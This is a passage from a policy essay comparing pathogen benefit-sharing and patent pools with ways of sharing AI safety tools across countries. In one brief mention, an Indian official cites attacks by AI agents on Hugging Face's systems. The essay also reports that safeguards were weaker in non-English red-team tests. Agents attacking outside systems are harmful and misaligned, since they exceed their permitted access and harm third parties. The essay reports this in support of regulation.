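The third reason is that nobody may be able to show which sequences a product came from. Suppose a company trains an AI model on millions of viral sequences and asks it to design a treatment that works against many coronaviruses. Training adjusts a large set of shared numbers instead of storing each sequence separately, and every sequence affects many of the same numbers. Later rounds of training on laboratory results change them again. Love says no one can isolate a single sequence as the cause of the design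 unless the model has memorised it. A country that claimed a share of the sales could not prove that its sequences led to the treatment.

Under Love's proposal, each government that joined the agreement would require any manufacturer selling pandemic products in its territory to show a binding contract with WHO. The contract would require the manufacturer to provide the 20% share in a pandemic emergency, whether or not it had used anything from PABS. The share would cover only pandemic uses of a product, so a company selling an old arthritis drug that also helped pandemic patients would owe nothing on what it sold for arthritis.

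In lesser emergencies, the contract would give WHO options to obtain products but would not set a fixed percentage. Love argues that a company can find another source for a virus much more easily than it can replace a market such as France or Brazil.

The weak point is how many countries would take part. Vaccine is scarce early in a pandemic, so if only 50 small markets demanded the contract, a manufacturer could sell its whole output elsewhere. Love accepts that enough countries would have to enforce the rule, and suggests that donors who buy medicines could also require the contract. The rule would therefore need the EU or several other large buyers. The United States, the largest drug market, left WHO in January 2026. Some governments also oppose the idea because they do not want to enforce the share, or doubt that others would.

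### The case for keeping the link

South Centre published its brief in April, before Love's note, but KEI's general position was already well known. It argues that countries have sovereign rights over their pathogens and that the agreement puts access and benefits on an equal footing. On this view, a country that releases its sequences without a contract gives up its rights in return for a promise that other governments will regulate their own companies. Third World Network makes a similar argument against the hybrid model's open route. COVID-19 gave countries good reason to be wary of such promises.

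Standard contracts could also require companies to share more than doses. The December drafts require them to license know-how and cell lines, which would help countries make their own vaccines. Love's clause for pandemic emergencies secures the 20% share, and his note leaves most technology transfer to other parts of the agreement.

The objection about tracing is weaker for some contracts than others. A yearly payment on products that used PABS data requires somebody to link each product to the data. But under the federated model's contract, a manufacturer promises a share of its products in return for access, and WHO could enforce that promise without knowing which sequence mattered. WHO would get nothing from a company that never registers, so Love's first reason still holds.

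The two approaches can be combined, and Love says that his clause would leave WHO free to keep contracts, registration and identifiers. South Centre criticised the March draft because it did not make governments require their companies to sign, which a rule at the point of sale would do. The remaining disagreement is over whether a country may refuse to release a sequence to someone who has not signed. Supporters of the African position tend to understate the risk that a refusal would delay a vaccine for their own people too.

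### What each design would do with a published safety method

If a university publishes a test that shows whether a chatbot will help someone commit bank fraud, regulators and AI companies everywhere can use it without a contract, as they can any published method.

Charging developers to use a fraud test would be a mistake. A company that pays to use a virus sequence gets a chance to make money from it, but a developer that runs a fraud test is mostly protecting other people, and it could avoid the charge by skipping the test. Any duty to share benefits should therefore fall on selling AI systems, and safety methods should be free to use.

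A fund like Cali's meets this condition because it charges companies by size and sector. AI companies could pay 0.1% of their revenue towards testers and computers in countries that have neither, regardless of which safety methods the companies used. The charge should be based on revenue rather than profit, since a fast-growing AI company can make losses for years. The payment would have to be compulsory or buy something companies want, such as a certificate that exempts them from similar charges in each country.

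The federated model suits material that holders share only with vetted institutions, such as hazardous biology questions. It adds nothing for a test that is already public. A regulator could send a model, or a connection to one, to the secure system that holds the questions and get back a score, without the questions ever leaving that system. But whoever ran the system would learn which models the regulator was investigating, so a developer should not run it when its own products are being tested. The regulator would also have to trust a score that it could not check line by line.

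Under a hybrid system, the holder of each method would choose between open release, registration and a contract. That matches the sorting of methods by risk, but a country that releases its sequences openly gives up its own claim to benefits, while a developer that keeps a harmless test under contract deprives everyone else of it. An AI version would need open release as the default, and a holder who wanted conditions should have to explain what misuse those conditions would prevent.

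Love's design carries over best, because it does not depend on knowing which method a developer used or where it came from. A group of governments could require any company selling them an AI system to have a contract with a shared testing body. The contract might require the company to train local testers, give them access to the system, and warn them of serious faults. Companies could still use any published safety method without asking.

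AI systems are harder to stop at a border than vaccines. People can use a foreign chatbot online without any regulator having approved it, and an open-weight model may have no seller. Governments have more control over what they buy, so they could start with the systems that their schools, hospitals and tax offices use.

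## What do patent pools do well, and what can they not transfer?

Countries can withhold a virus or a plant because they control the place it comes from. Companies control inventions through patents, which let an owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for about 20 years. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, or through one body, on set terms.

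Patent pools have helped bring cheap HIV medicine to millions of people. A similar WHO effort for COVID-19 products achieved very little, partly because companies stayed away and partly because a patent contains only some of what a manufacturer needs to know.

### Aircraft patents in 1917

When the United States entered the First World War, the most important American aircraft patents belonged to two rival groups, the successors of the Wright brothers and those of Glenn Curtiss. Under pressure from the armed services, the industry formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on 24 July 1917. Members could use one another's patents under a shared licence, and the pool soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper on the association's early years. The government no longer had to bargain with each owner or fight long court cases. The pool lasted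 until 1975, when the Justice Department negotiated its end.

The US aircraft patent pool of 1917 is the standard example of a pool breaking a deadlock, but *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) argues that there was no deadlock. The government dominated the market, and the paper finds that patents kept no manufacturer out of it. On its account, officials created the story of a deadlock, and the government used its buying power to take over the Wright and Curtiss patents. Anyone who proposes a pool for AI should therefore first check that patents are the obstacle.

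### Why separate owners charge too much

The economist Augustin Cournot showed in 1838 that when separate owners each set the price of something buyers need, everybody can end up worse off, including the owners. Suppose a product needs four patents, each with a different owner, and manufacturers buy 100 − *P* licences when the total fee is *P*. Each owner sets a fee *r* to maximise *r* × (100 − *P*), taking the others' fees as given, so *r* = 100 − *P*. All four owners charge the same, so *P* = 4*r* and *r* = 20.

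| | Fee per owner | Total fee | Licences sold | Income per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate owners | 20 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| One pool | 12.50 | 50 | 50 | 625 |

Manufacturers pay less under the pool and the patent owners earn more, because an owner setting its own fee ignores the sales that the other three lose when that fee is high. The pool also saves on negotiations.

The result depends on the product needing all four patents. If the patents instead cover four rival ways of doing the same job, a manufacturer needs only one, so separate owners compete on price. A pool would end that competition and raise the fee.

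### How a medicine gets into the Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool (MPP) is a non-profit that Unitaid, a global health funder, set up in 2010. It collects licences from drug companies and passes them on to manufacturers of generic medicines, who sell in poorer countries. Ordinary pools, by contrast, mostly serve the patent owners.

The Medicines Patent Pool begins by choosing a medicine that low- and middle-income countries need and asking the patent holder for a licence. The company can refuse. If it agrees, the two sides settle which countries the licence will cover. The licence for long-acting cabotegravir, an HIV injection from ViiV Healthcare, covers 133 countries, according to the pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These are all low-income and lower-middle-income countries, all of sub-Saharan Africa, and places where ViiV has no patent on the drug.

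The licence also limits how the generic versions can be used. In 2022 ViiV allowed them only for preventing HIV infection. In July 2025 it added treatment, in combination with a second injection, and extended the original licence to private sales in ten countries, including India, Egypt and Vietnam. Generic manufacturers pay ViiV a royalty on their sales in those ten countries. According to CERDI (2026), a French centre for development research, royalties are low or zero in most places.

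MPP then signs non-exclusive sublicences with generic manufacturers, so several firms compete and the price falls. Aurobindo, Cipla and Viatris hold the sublicences for cabotegravir. Before they can sell, manufacturers must meet strict quality standards, which usually means getting approval from WHO's prequalification programme or a demanding national regulator.

A manufacturer can also combine medicines from different owners. Managing IP's *Medicines Patent Pool model increases access to medicine with solid business case* reports that generic firms could put ViiV's HIV drug dolutegravir and Gilead's tenofovir into a single pill because MPP had licences from both. This is the closest MPP comes to the problem of the four owners. A pill with tenofovir, lamivudine and dolutegravir is now the most widely used HIV treatment in the world. Manufacturers with MPP licences supplied 286 million monthly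 packs of it in 2025, enough for about 23.5 million people for the year.

### What the licences have achieved

The Medicines Patent Pool (MPP) has fewer than 50 staff. By the end of 2025 it had licensed 44 products from 22 companies, and generic manufacturers had supplied 62.14 billion doses.

MPP publishes two estimates of the effect on health. One compares actual health outcomes with what would have happened if patients had not got these products at all. The other compares them with what would have happened without MPP's licences, when some patients would have got the medicines in other ways.

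| 2010 to 2025 | Effect of the products | Effect of the licences |
|---|---|---|
| Years of treatment | 167.95 million | 6.7 million |
| HIV treatment failures averted | 21 million | 540,000 |
| Deaths averted | 2.2 million | 62,000 |
| Years of healthy life saved | 51 million | 1.4 million |

The licences account for about 3% of the deaths averted. That is still a large benefit from a small organisation, and MPP estimates the savings at $2.6 billion. But the 2.2 million figure includes the benefit of the medicines themselves, so it should not be cited as the achievement of pooling. Both columns come from MPP's own modelling.

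Independent economists have reached a similar view by other methods. Galasso and Schankerman (2024), in *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, studied what happened in low- and middle-income countries after a patent entered the Medicines Patent Pool (MPP). Licensing rose immediately and by a large amount, but the number of firms selling the drug and the volume sold rose much less. They attribute the difference to the way MPP bundles countries, which gives a generic firm the right to sell in more than 100 countries with one signature, whether or not it plans to enter most of them.

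*Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang, 2019) uses data on licence contracts, public drug purchases, clinical trials and drug approvals. UMass Amherst, where Wang worked, summarises the results as substantial increases in the supply of generic drugs, and more clinical trials and approved products after a compound enters the pool. So pooling does not seem to have discouraged companies from doing research here. These results call for caution because the pool and the companies choose which drugs to include, and they may choose drugs whose sales were about to grow anyway.

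A licence also does little where nobody pays for the medicine. International donors buy HIV drugs in very large quantities, and 26 million people now take treatments based on dolutegravir under MPP's licence. Viral hepatitis kills 1.3 million people a year but has attracted very little aid. Although treatment is cheap, generic manufacturers had supplied only about 2 million courses of the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir by the end of 2025. In 2022 Novartis licensed the leukaemia drug nilotinib, the first patented cancer medicine to be licensed in this way. Patients first received it under the licence in 2025, in El Salvador, Indonesia and the Philippines, and the supply so far is enough to treat about 800 people for a year.

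### Did the sewing-machine pool slow invention?

The first American patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, ran from 1856 to 1877. It brought together the firms whose patents covered the working parts of a sewing machine, and it ended years of lawsuits. The economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser compared invention before, during and after the pool, and found that firms took out fewer patents while it lasted, with the sharpest fall among its members.

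A fall in patents could just mean that firms no longer needed them for protection, so Lampe and Moser also tracked how many stitches per minute the machines could sew. Sewing speed also improved more slowly under the pool.

One industry might be a special case, but Lampe and Moser later studied 20 industries in the 1930s, when the American government temporarily tolerated pools. Patenting fell 16% after a pool formed, according to Written Description's *Lampe & Moser on Patent Pools* (2012). The decline came mainly from fields in which competitors had pooled rival technologies, where Cournot's argument counts against pooling.

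These results do not contradict Wang's, because the companies that license to MPP still compete with each other in rich countries, where they earn most of their money, and the licences cover markets they had mostly ignored. A pool of AI safety methods would be closer to the sewing-machine case if the leading developers shared everything with each other and agreed to stop improving safety once they met a common standard. It would be closer to MPP if they kept competing over safety and shared the methods they developed with regulators and smaller companies.

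### Countries missing from the list

A company that licenses voluntarily can leave out any country where it expects to sell at a good price. These are usually upper-middle-income countries outside Africa. Pfizer's 2021 licence for its COVID-19 treatment, nirmatrelvir, covered 95 countries with about 53% of the world's people but left out Brazil. Many Brazilians are poor, but Pfizer wanted to sell the drug there itself because enough people and public hospitals could pay for it.

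Some governments have instead issued compulsory licences, which let others make or import a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Colombia, which was outside the main dolutegravir licence, issued one in 2024.

MPP can push for a longer list of countries, but its only real leverage is to walk away, which would leave the poorest countries with nothing. It has often done well within that limit. The cabotegravir licence, for example, was extended to more uses and markets after it was signed. Still, relying on goodwill hurts middle-income countries, which are too rich to receive charity but can't afford full price.

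### The pool that drug companies ignored

WHO, Costa Rica and other partners launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) in May 2020. Companies were to share patents, data and know-how for vaccines, tests and treatments so that factories everywhere could make them, but no large drug company did. According to WHO's closing announcement, carried by MyJoyOnline as *WHO introduces Health Technology Access Pool*, C-TAP had six licences covering 15 technologies, most of them research tools and tests.

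Wemos' *Make pooling work to end pandemics* (2022), an interview study by a Dutch health campaign group, looked into why. At that point the contributors were public bodies, Spain's national research council and the US National Institutes of Health. Their licences came from late 2021 onwards, after the largest waves of infection.

The drug industry argued that patents were not the cause of the shortage and that companies were already transferring technology to partners of their choice. A Pfizer representative told Wemos that some of the ideas behind C-TAP did not fit how drug development now works. Companies had little reason to think otherwise, because they could sell every dose they made and joining C-TAP would have created competitors.

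C-TAP also had almost nothing to bargain with. It had $300,000 in seed funding over two years and about $3 million more from member states over five. It relied on consultants and part-time staff and had no plan for approaching patent holders. Because it was part of the WHO division that deals with regulation, it hesitated over unapproved products, and talks about CORBEVAX, a low-cost vaccine from Texas, ended without a licence. The owner of one candidate product lost interest as soon as regulators approved it. An interviewee described a vicious circle in which C-TAP got no results because it lacked staff, and got no money for staff because it lacked results.

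Better management would have helped, but probably not enough to win over Pfizer or Moderna. Ellen 't Hoen, who directs the group Medicines Law & Policy, told Wemos that governments should have made sharing a condition of public research funding. Wemos adds that they could have required it in their vaccine purchase contracts. Companies needed something from governments at that point. Only 43 of WHO's 194 member states had endorsed the initiative, six of them in Europe, so the governments with the most buying power mostly stayed out.

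A senior Gates Foundation officer raised a different objection, saying that no idle factories were waiting for permission and that the difficulties went well beyond manufacturing.

In January 2024 WHO replaced C-TAP with the Health Technology Access Pool, later renamed the Health Technology Access Programme, which also covers diseases other than COVID-19. It started with a licence for rapid tests that SD Biosensor, a South Korean company, had signed in December 2023. The licence includes know-how and materials as well as legal rights, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Rapid diagnostic testing (RDT) technology*. According to WHO slides on the programme, it covers every country except those where SD Biosensor has factories, and there have been five applications for sublicences. The first sublicence went to Codix Bio of Nigeria in May 2025 (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025). Codix is starting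 with malaria tests and has since received the Nigerian regulator's certificate for good manufacturing practice.

The new scheme is more practical than C-TAP and much smaller. It took 17 months to go from the company's signature to the first manufacturer, for a test far simpler than a vaccine.

### What Afrigen had to work out for itself

In June 2021 WHO chose Afrigen Biologics, a company in Cape Town, to make an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 and teach other manufacturers how to make it. WHO hoped that Moderna or Pfizer and BioNTech would share their methods. According to Health Policy Watch's *Has South Africa made Moderna's vaccine?*, none of them responded, so Afrigen's scientists worked from published sources. They chose Moderna's vaccine because the company had said it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents.

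The virus's genome and the patents were public, and the patents' owner had promised not to sue, but Afrigen still had to work out by experiment how to make the vaccine. *Our project, your problem?*, a case study of the programme, reports that Afrigen had a candidate within six months. This impressive result shows that a skilled team with money can often recover know-how. But a candidate needs much more work before a regulator will approve it as a vaccine, and a delay of months matters in a pandemic.

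Transferring the knowledge took years. By the end of 2025, all 13 manufacturers in the programme had received training at Afrigen, but only Biovac in South Africa, Sinergium in Argentina and BioE in India had completed the transfer, although according to the foreword to the annual report, four had reproduced the process in their own plants. Three plants met the standard for making medicines, and MPP expected three more to do so by the end of 2026.

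Moderna's promise also applied only during the pandemic and in a limited number of countries, according to *The Future of Epidemic and Pandemic Vaccines*, so a manufacturer could invest in a factory and then find that the promise had lapsed. Patent holders can still sue over new mRNA vaccines for other diseases, which the factories will need to make. Devex's *Moderna's patents stand in way of mRNA vaccine hub's grand vision* treats this as a serious obstacle. So patents do matter in this case, mostly once there is a product to sell.

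The big vaccine makers instead began building plants in poorer countries. These plants typically just fill vials with vaccine made in Europe, which brings jobs and some supply but doesn't transfer the difficult knowledge of how to make the vaccine.

Nobody yet knows whether the programme's factories can survive between pandemics. Its second phase, which began in October 2025, is meant to establish self-supporting production in at least ten countries by 2030, with capacity for 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic. Biovac plans a large expansion by the end of 2028 with a €75 million loan from the European Investment Bank, according to ABC News' *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (2026).

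### Do patents stand in the way of AI safety?

Patents do not seem to have kept developers from using AI safety methods so far, though patents on these methods are hard to count because patent offices have no separate class for AI safety. Companies do patent general AI techniques. Google holds US patents on dropout, which helps keep a neural network from memorising its training examples, and on the attention-based design behind today's language models, but other developers have used both for years.

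Much of the best-known safety work is also public. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind described training neural networks with human feedback in a 2017 paper. Once an idea is public, generally nobody can patent it unless they have already applied, though American law gives the inventor a year after disclosure to do so. European law does not allow patents on mathematical methods or computer programs as such, which makes many safety techniques hard to patent there. A patent applies only in countries that grant it. A ministry in Malawi that runs an evaluation probably infringes no patent, because few AI companies would pay to file there.

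Some companies have also promised to limit how they enforce their patents. In 2013 Google pledged not to sue users and developers of open-source software over certain patents unless they sued first. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively, with a broad exception for anyone who threatens a claim against the company or does things that harm it or its users. The widely used Apache open-source licence is firmer. Anyone who contributes code under it also licenses the patents that the contribution needs, and that licence ends only for someone who sues over patents in the software.

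Moderna's case is a reason to prefer a contractual promise not to assert patents over one posted on a company's website, because a regulator can plan around a contract more safely. MPP has two such contracts with companies, for the HIV drugs nevirapine and darunavir.

Patents could become a problem later if governments start to require a particular watermark or monitoring method, because the patent holder could then charge every developer who has to comply. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards, guards against this by asking participants to license any patents essential to its standards without royalties. Whoever writes AI safety standards could adopt the same rule now, while it would cost companies little.

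Other legal obstacles are more like the ones patent pools address. Some dataset licences forbid commercial use. Several large developers also bar customers from using a model's answers to build competing models, and a small company that trains a safety filter on those answers may not be sure whether it is breaking this rule. A pool could help in the way MPP helped with the combined pill, by clearing the rights to a test set, a filter and a scoring program once, so that people could use them together without having to get each permission themselves.

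### What a pool would have to hold

Patents are poorly suited to sharing safety knowledge because developers keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets. A patented invention has at least been published, but a secret training recipe has not, and a licence to use it would be useless without the recipe itself. Some of those recipes should stay secret because sharing them would also advance AI capabilities. To transfer the rest, a pool would need to get the people who know the methods to teach them.

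A regulator might download a published test for dangerous hacking skill, run it on a model and get a low score. The model may be harmless, or the staff may have prompted it badly, given it too few attempts, or left out the software tools that an attacker would use. An experienced evaluator can recognize a suspiciously low score, but published papers rarely describe how to recognize one.

The mRNA programme suggests a remedy, which is to make recipients reproduce a known result before they try a new one. For AI, that means each test in the pool should come with:

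- the scores that its makers got on a model anyone can download, with the settings they used
- records of failed attempts and common mistakes
- a few weeks of help from somebody who has run it
- enough computing power to repeat the original run

A regulator whose scores match the makers' can trust its own results on a model nobody has tested. If the scores do not match, it learns this before relying on those results. Only three or four of the 13 trained manufacturers succeeded, which suggests that course attendance is a bad measure of success. The pool should instead count the institutions that can reproduce a result without help.

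A regulator would also need access to the internals of closed models, which it cannot buy the way a drug manufacturer buys ingredients. The developer would have to contribute that access to the pool, through a connection the developer can monitor.

One part of MPP's work that would transfer easily is MedsPaL, a free database of patents and licences for 208 health products. Procurement offices use it to find out what they may buy. Officials in a small country have no similar place to look up which safety methods exist, who holds them and on what terms. Creating such a list would not require developers' permission, and it could direct readers to the open repositories where many tools are already available.

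C-TAP's experience suggests that developers have little to gain from joining a pool, so the request has to come from somebody who is offering them money. MPP has persuaded universities, including Columbia and Michigan, to build access for poorer countries into their licences for inventions, and the US National Institutes of Health drew on MPP's wording for a similar policy. Public funders of AI safety research could require grant holders to deposit their methods, with the reference results, in the pool. Governments that buy AI systems could ask the same of sellers. This would not reach everything that developers hold, but it would give the pool useful methods before it had to persuade any company to volunteer.

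### Borrowing the limits in pool licences

Pool licences let a company share a valuable product while keeping some control over who uses it and for what. The holder of a sensitive safety method wants to do the same.

| Term in a medicine licence | Version for an AI safety method | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Sales only in listed countries | Use by any vetted institution, except in named countries | A file crosses borders more easily than a crate of pills |
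| Only certain uses, such as preventing HIV | Testing and monitoring only, with no training of models on the material | The same file serves both uses |
| Approval by a strict regulator | Matching the reference results and passing a security check | No regulator yet approves AI evaluators |
| Royalties in richer markets | Free for public bodies, with a fee for companies | Few methods earn enough to be worth charging for |
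| No exclusive rights | The same | None |

The country list is the term that most needs changing. SD Biosensor's licence covers everywhere except a few named places, and a safety pool should work the same way. A list of permitted countries leaves out any state that nobody thought about, and upper-middle-income countries would probably lose out again. A developer might give a monitoring tool to Malawi but try to sell it to Brazil, where far more people use its chatbot. If holders had to name the countries they exclude and explain why, it would be easier to tell commercial reasons from security ones.

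The limit on uses is harder to judge. Drug companies accept it because inspectors can visit a generic manufacturer's factory and customs officers can check its products. Someone who trains a model on a hazardous test set leaves far less to inspect. Low-risk methods do not need the limit, but holders of hazardous material would be unwise to rely on a contractual limit unless someone can detect a breach.

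## Which AI safety tools already cross borders, and on what terms?

Some safety tools already reach other countries without a pool or a treaty. Anyone can download, without signing anything, the software that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test models. But when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it gave access only to organisations it had chosen, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software.

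Governments have also begun to build their own shared collections and programmes. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India and its partners proposed a shared collection of safety tools, especially for countries with few resources.

### The Trusted AI Commons

The proposal came from the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, which India chaired with Brazil and Japan. Members of the group met researchers and officials before the summit to discuss whether the world needed such a store and whether it should hold datasets, benchmarks and tools, according to *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, a notice from CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

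The group then wrote the Framework for the Trusted AI Commons, quoted and described in *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Indian think tank CPPR. Most governments agree on principles for responsible AI, but many lack the tools, technical support and institutions to apply them. To address this, the framework sets out an open, federated repository to which many contributors add evaluations, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. India hosts a small secretariat, and a steering group meets informally twice a year.

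A country can adapt a tool from the Commons without adopting anyone else's laws. It owes nothing in return, and the framework creates no liability or duty to comply. For example, a procurement office in Tanzania could use a shared benchmark to check whether software it is about to buy treats applicants fairly, and the vendor would not have to cooperate.

Many governments support the Commons, partly because support requires nothing of them. In the summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), 90 countries (including the United States and China), the European Union and a UN agricultural fund recognise the Commons as a voluntary platform that all can use. CPPR reports that a smaller group of 22 countries and UNICEF went further and endorsed the Commons itself. The countries include Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but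 not the United States.

*Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview for the research centre Carnegie India, reports that the 22 countries instead endorsed a guidance note on AI governance from the same working group. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026), an article in a magazine sympathetic to the Indian government, also says they endorsed the note. The declaration calls it the Commons' own guidance note, so governments may have endorsed the note and the Commons together. No government promises to contribute tools in either version.

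The Commons had little to offer users in its first months. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group, said in the June interview that the organisers were still gathering resources and had yet to announce the repository. The Commons had not received enough funding to develop anything itself, so it would start by making other people's work easier to find and might later steer research towards the gaps. The framework document was already available to read, and IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of what the summit produced, includes it.

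India's safety institute was also unfinished. In October 2026, the chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission still spoke of formally setting up the institute as a future step, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

The summit also launched a Global AI Impact Commons, which Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) treat separately in their review of the summit's results. It collects examples of AI in use, and had several case studies by June. An education ministry, for example, can look there for a system that has helped schools elsewhere. The Impact Commons is meant to help countries adopt AI, while the Trusted AI Commons is supposed to help them check it.

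India has tried this approach before. During its G20 presidency, it offered a repository of digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, and it has promoted a cybersecurity portal at the United Nations (Basu, 2026, *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*). Basu finds the results relatively modest so far, and says repositories appeal to Indian diplomats because they help poorer countries without forcing India to side with Washington, Brussels or Beijing.

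Basu also argues that listing a good practice does not transfer technology or pay anyone to use it, and that a repository should publish criticisms of the tools it holds as well as their benefits. Published criticisms would be particularly useful for safety tests, because a regulator needs to know that a bias test misses caste bias, or that a filter misreads Swahili slang, before relying on either.

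Ravindran defends the light terms, saying that almost none of the countries that supported the guidance note would have done so if it had been prescriptive. That is probably right, and the same is likely true of the Commons. But voluntary terms do not explain the missing budget, since governments can fund the Commons without regulating its users.

### Free software and a catalogue

The British institute released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 under a standard open-source licence, which requires only that people who pass on the code keep the copyright notice. An Inspect test has a dataset of questions, a procedure for getting the model to answer them, and a scorer that marks the answers. Outside contributors have added a large collection of ready-made tests. British taxpayers fund the core software, but users pay to run the models they test.

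A simple test can cost little. If a ministry asks a chatbot 10,000 questions, each question and its answer together use 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words for which developers charge), and the price is $10 per million tokens, the test uses 10 million tokens and costs $100. Paying a second model to mark the answers might double that. Tests in which an AI agent works for hours cost far more, but for many regulators the main expense is a person who can write Python code and tell whether a score makes sense.

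Inspect also works with a closed model, though it gives the ministry no access to the model's internals.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that offers platforms free software for finding and reviewing harmful content, including child sexual abuse material. It started in February 2025 with about $27 million from foundations and from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. Later that year, OpenAI worked with ROOST on two open-weight models that check whether a message breaks a written policy. A forum in Indonesia can write that policy itself instead of accepting an American company's categories. The smaller model needs a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many small platforms could afford.

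These tools are mostly filters for everyday harms. The funders have commercial reasons to support them, since good free filters protect the whole industry's reputation and may draw users to the sponsors' models. ROOST depends on money from companies whose priorities could change.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. Anyone can browse it, makers can submit their tools, and users can describe how a tool worked. It is a directory, so each tool keeps its maker's terms. During the New Delhi summit, the OECD, Mozilla, the French developer Mistral, ROOST and the British institute asked makers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026. They planned to list selected tools in the catalogue and use the submissions to shape the Trusted AI Commons. The OECD has also agreed to highlight the Commons' resources in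 its own collections.

Linking the collections should save users time searching, and it is a step towards the kind of public list that MedsPaL gives drug buyers. But the catalogue includes only what makers choose to submit, so it leaves out frontier developers' unpublished methods.

### Government testers and a southern network

Several governments test models together. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member, and neither China nor India was among the founders. In late 2025 the network changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

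The joint tests run by the international network of AI safety institutes are the closest thing yet to a transfer of know-how between governments. In an early pilot, institutes ran the same tests on the same open-weight model and found that small differences in settings changed the scores, which an institute working alone could not have noticed. In a later exercise led by Singapore, members translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and tried them on two open-weight models. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and the AI judge marking the answers made enough mistakes to need human checking.

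Network members pay their own staff and contribute translations and test data. Anyone can read the published findings, but regulators outside the network do not get to practice running the tests with more experienced colleagues. Kenya's part in the exercise suggests that a country without a frontier developer can contribute something the other members lack, in this case Kiswahili prompts and people who can judge the answers.

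A second network, the Global South AI Safety Research Network, began at the New Delhi summit. Its members also call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Ravindran, who is involved, describes it as a group of research institutes and civil society organisations that has the IndiaAI Mission's approval but no state backing.

The network has five main projects, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, a summary of the launch:

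- multilingual benchmarks
- a classification of safety problems that affect people because of their gender
- guidelines for buying AI systems
- methods of evaluation
- assessments of AI in healthcare

Speakers complained that the people who make safety decisions are far from the places where AI does the most harm. The purchasing guidelines may prove the most useful project, because governments buy AI systems even in countries without AI laws.

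Microsoft promised infrastructure and data to the network. The network may need this help because no government funds its members' joint work, but a network that tests AI products should be careful about relying on a company that sells them. Publishing the tests and results would let others check for favouritism.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use it to defend software. It named eleven outside partners at the launch, all with headquarters in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and asked partners to share what they learned so that others could benefit.

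The British institute tested the model too, so at least one foreign government body could examine it.

There is a good argument for starting with these companies, because when Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, people in Peru get the repair with the next update, without access to the model. The argument is weaker for software that only one country uses. The American partners would not look for flaws in a national tax portal or a local bank's app, but attackers might eventually find them with a similar model.

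Officials elsewhere also worried about the choice of partners. Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, cited the highly restricted Mythos model and attacks by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence of a dire need for regulation and guardrails. Ravindran thinks that because the most capable models are concentrated in two countries, India may need to deal with their governments as well as the companies.

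No international rule governs who should get a restricted model first. Anthropic's approach worked as emergency triage, but a company will naturally begin with organisations it knows, most of them in its own country. The company could reserve some places for national computer emergency teams, the public bodies that handle cyberattacks. Most countries have one, and these teams already deal with confidential reports of flaws.

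### The American and Chinese programmes

The American government prefers to export AI as a product. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees. The buyer pays for the rest. The order's stated aims include making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

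The security measures in these packages protect the AI system from attack, but the order does not require sellers to train the buyer's regulators or let them inspect the model. A health ministry that wants training or inspection rights has to negotiate for them before it signs.

CPPR sees the programme as a constraint on India's plans, because the United States rejects global governance of AI while its companies expand in India. It quotes a Mozilla executive's warning that "dependency-oriented partnerships are not true partnerships". India has not chosen between the two approaches. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of minerals and semiconductors, at the same summit where it presented the Commons.

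In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, where it would probably have its headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI to developing countries. These broad aims do not commit any Chinese company to share its safety methods.

Chinese developers may do more for foreign testers by releasing their models. A regulator that downloads an open-weight model can study its internals, repeat a test as often as it likes and keep the results private. With an American package built around a closed model, the regulator needs the seller's agreement to do any of this. Open weights also let anybody, including attackers, strip out the model's safeguards.

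In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese AI through websites and apps. Chinese developers should therefore still be able to share a published test suite abroad, but a laboratory might need a licence to give a foreign regulator an unpublished method for monitoring AI agents, depending on how officials interpret the final list.

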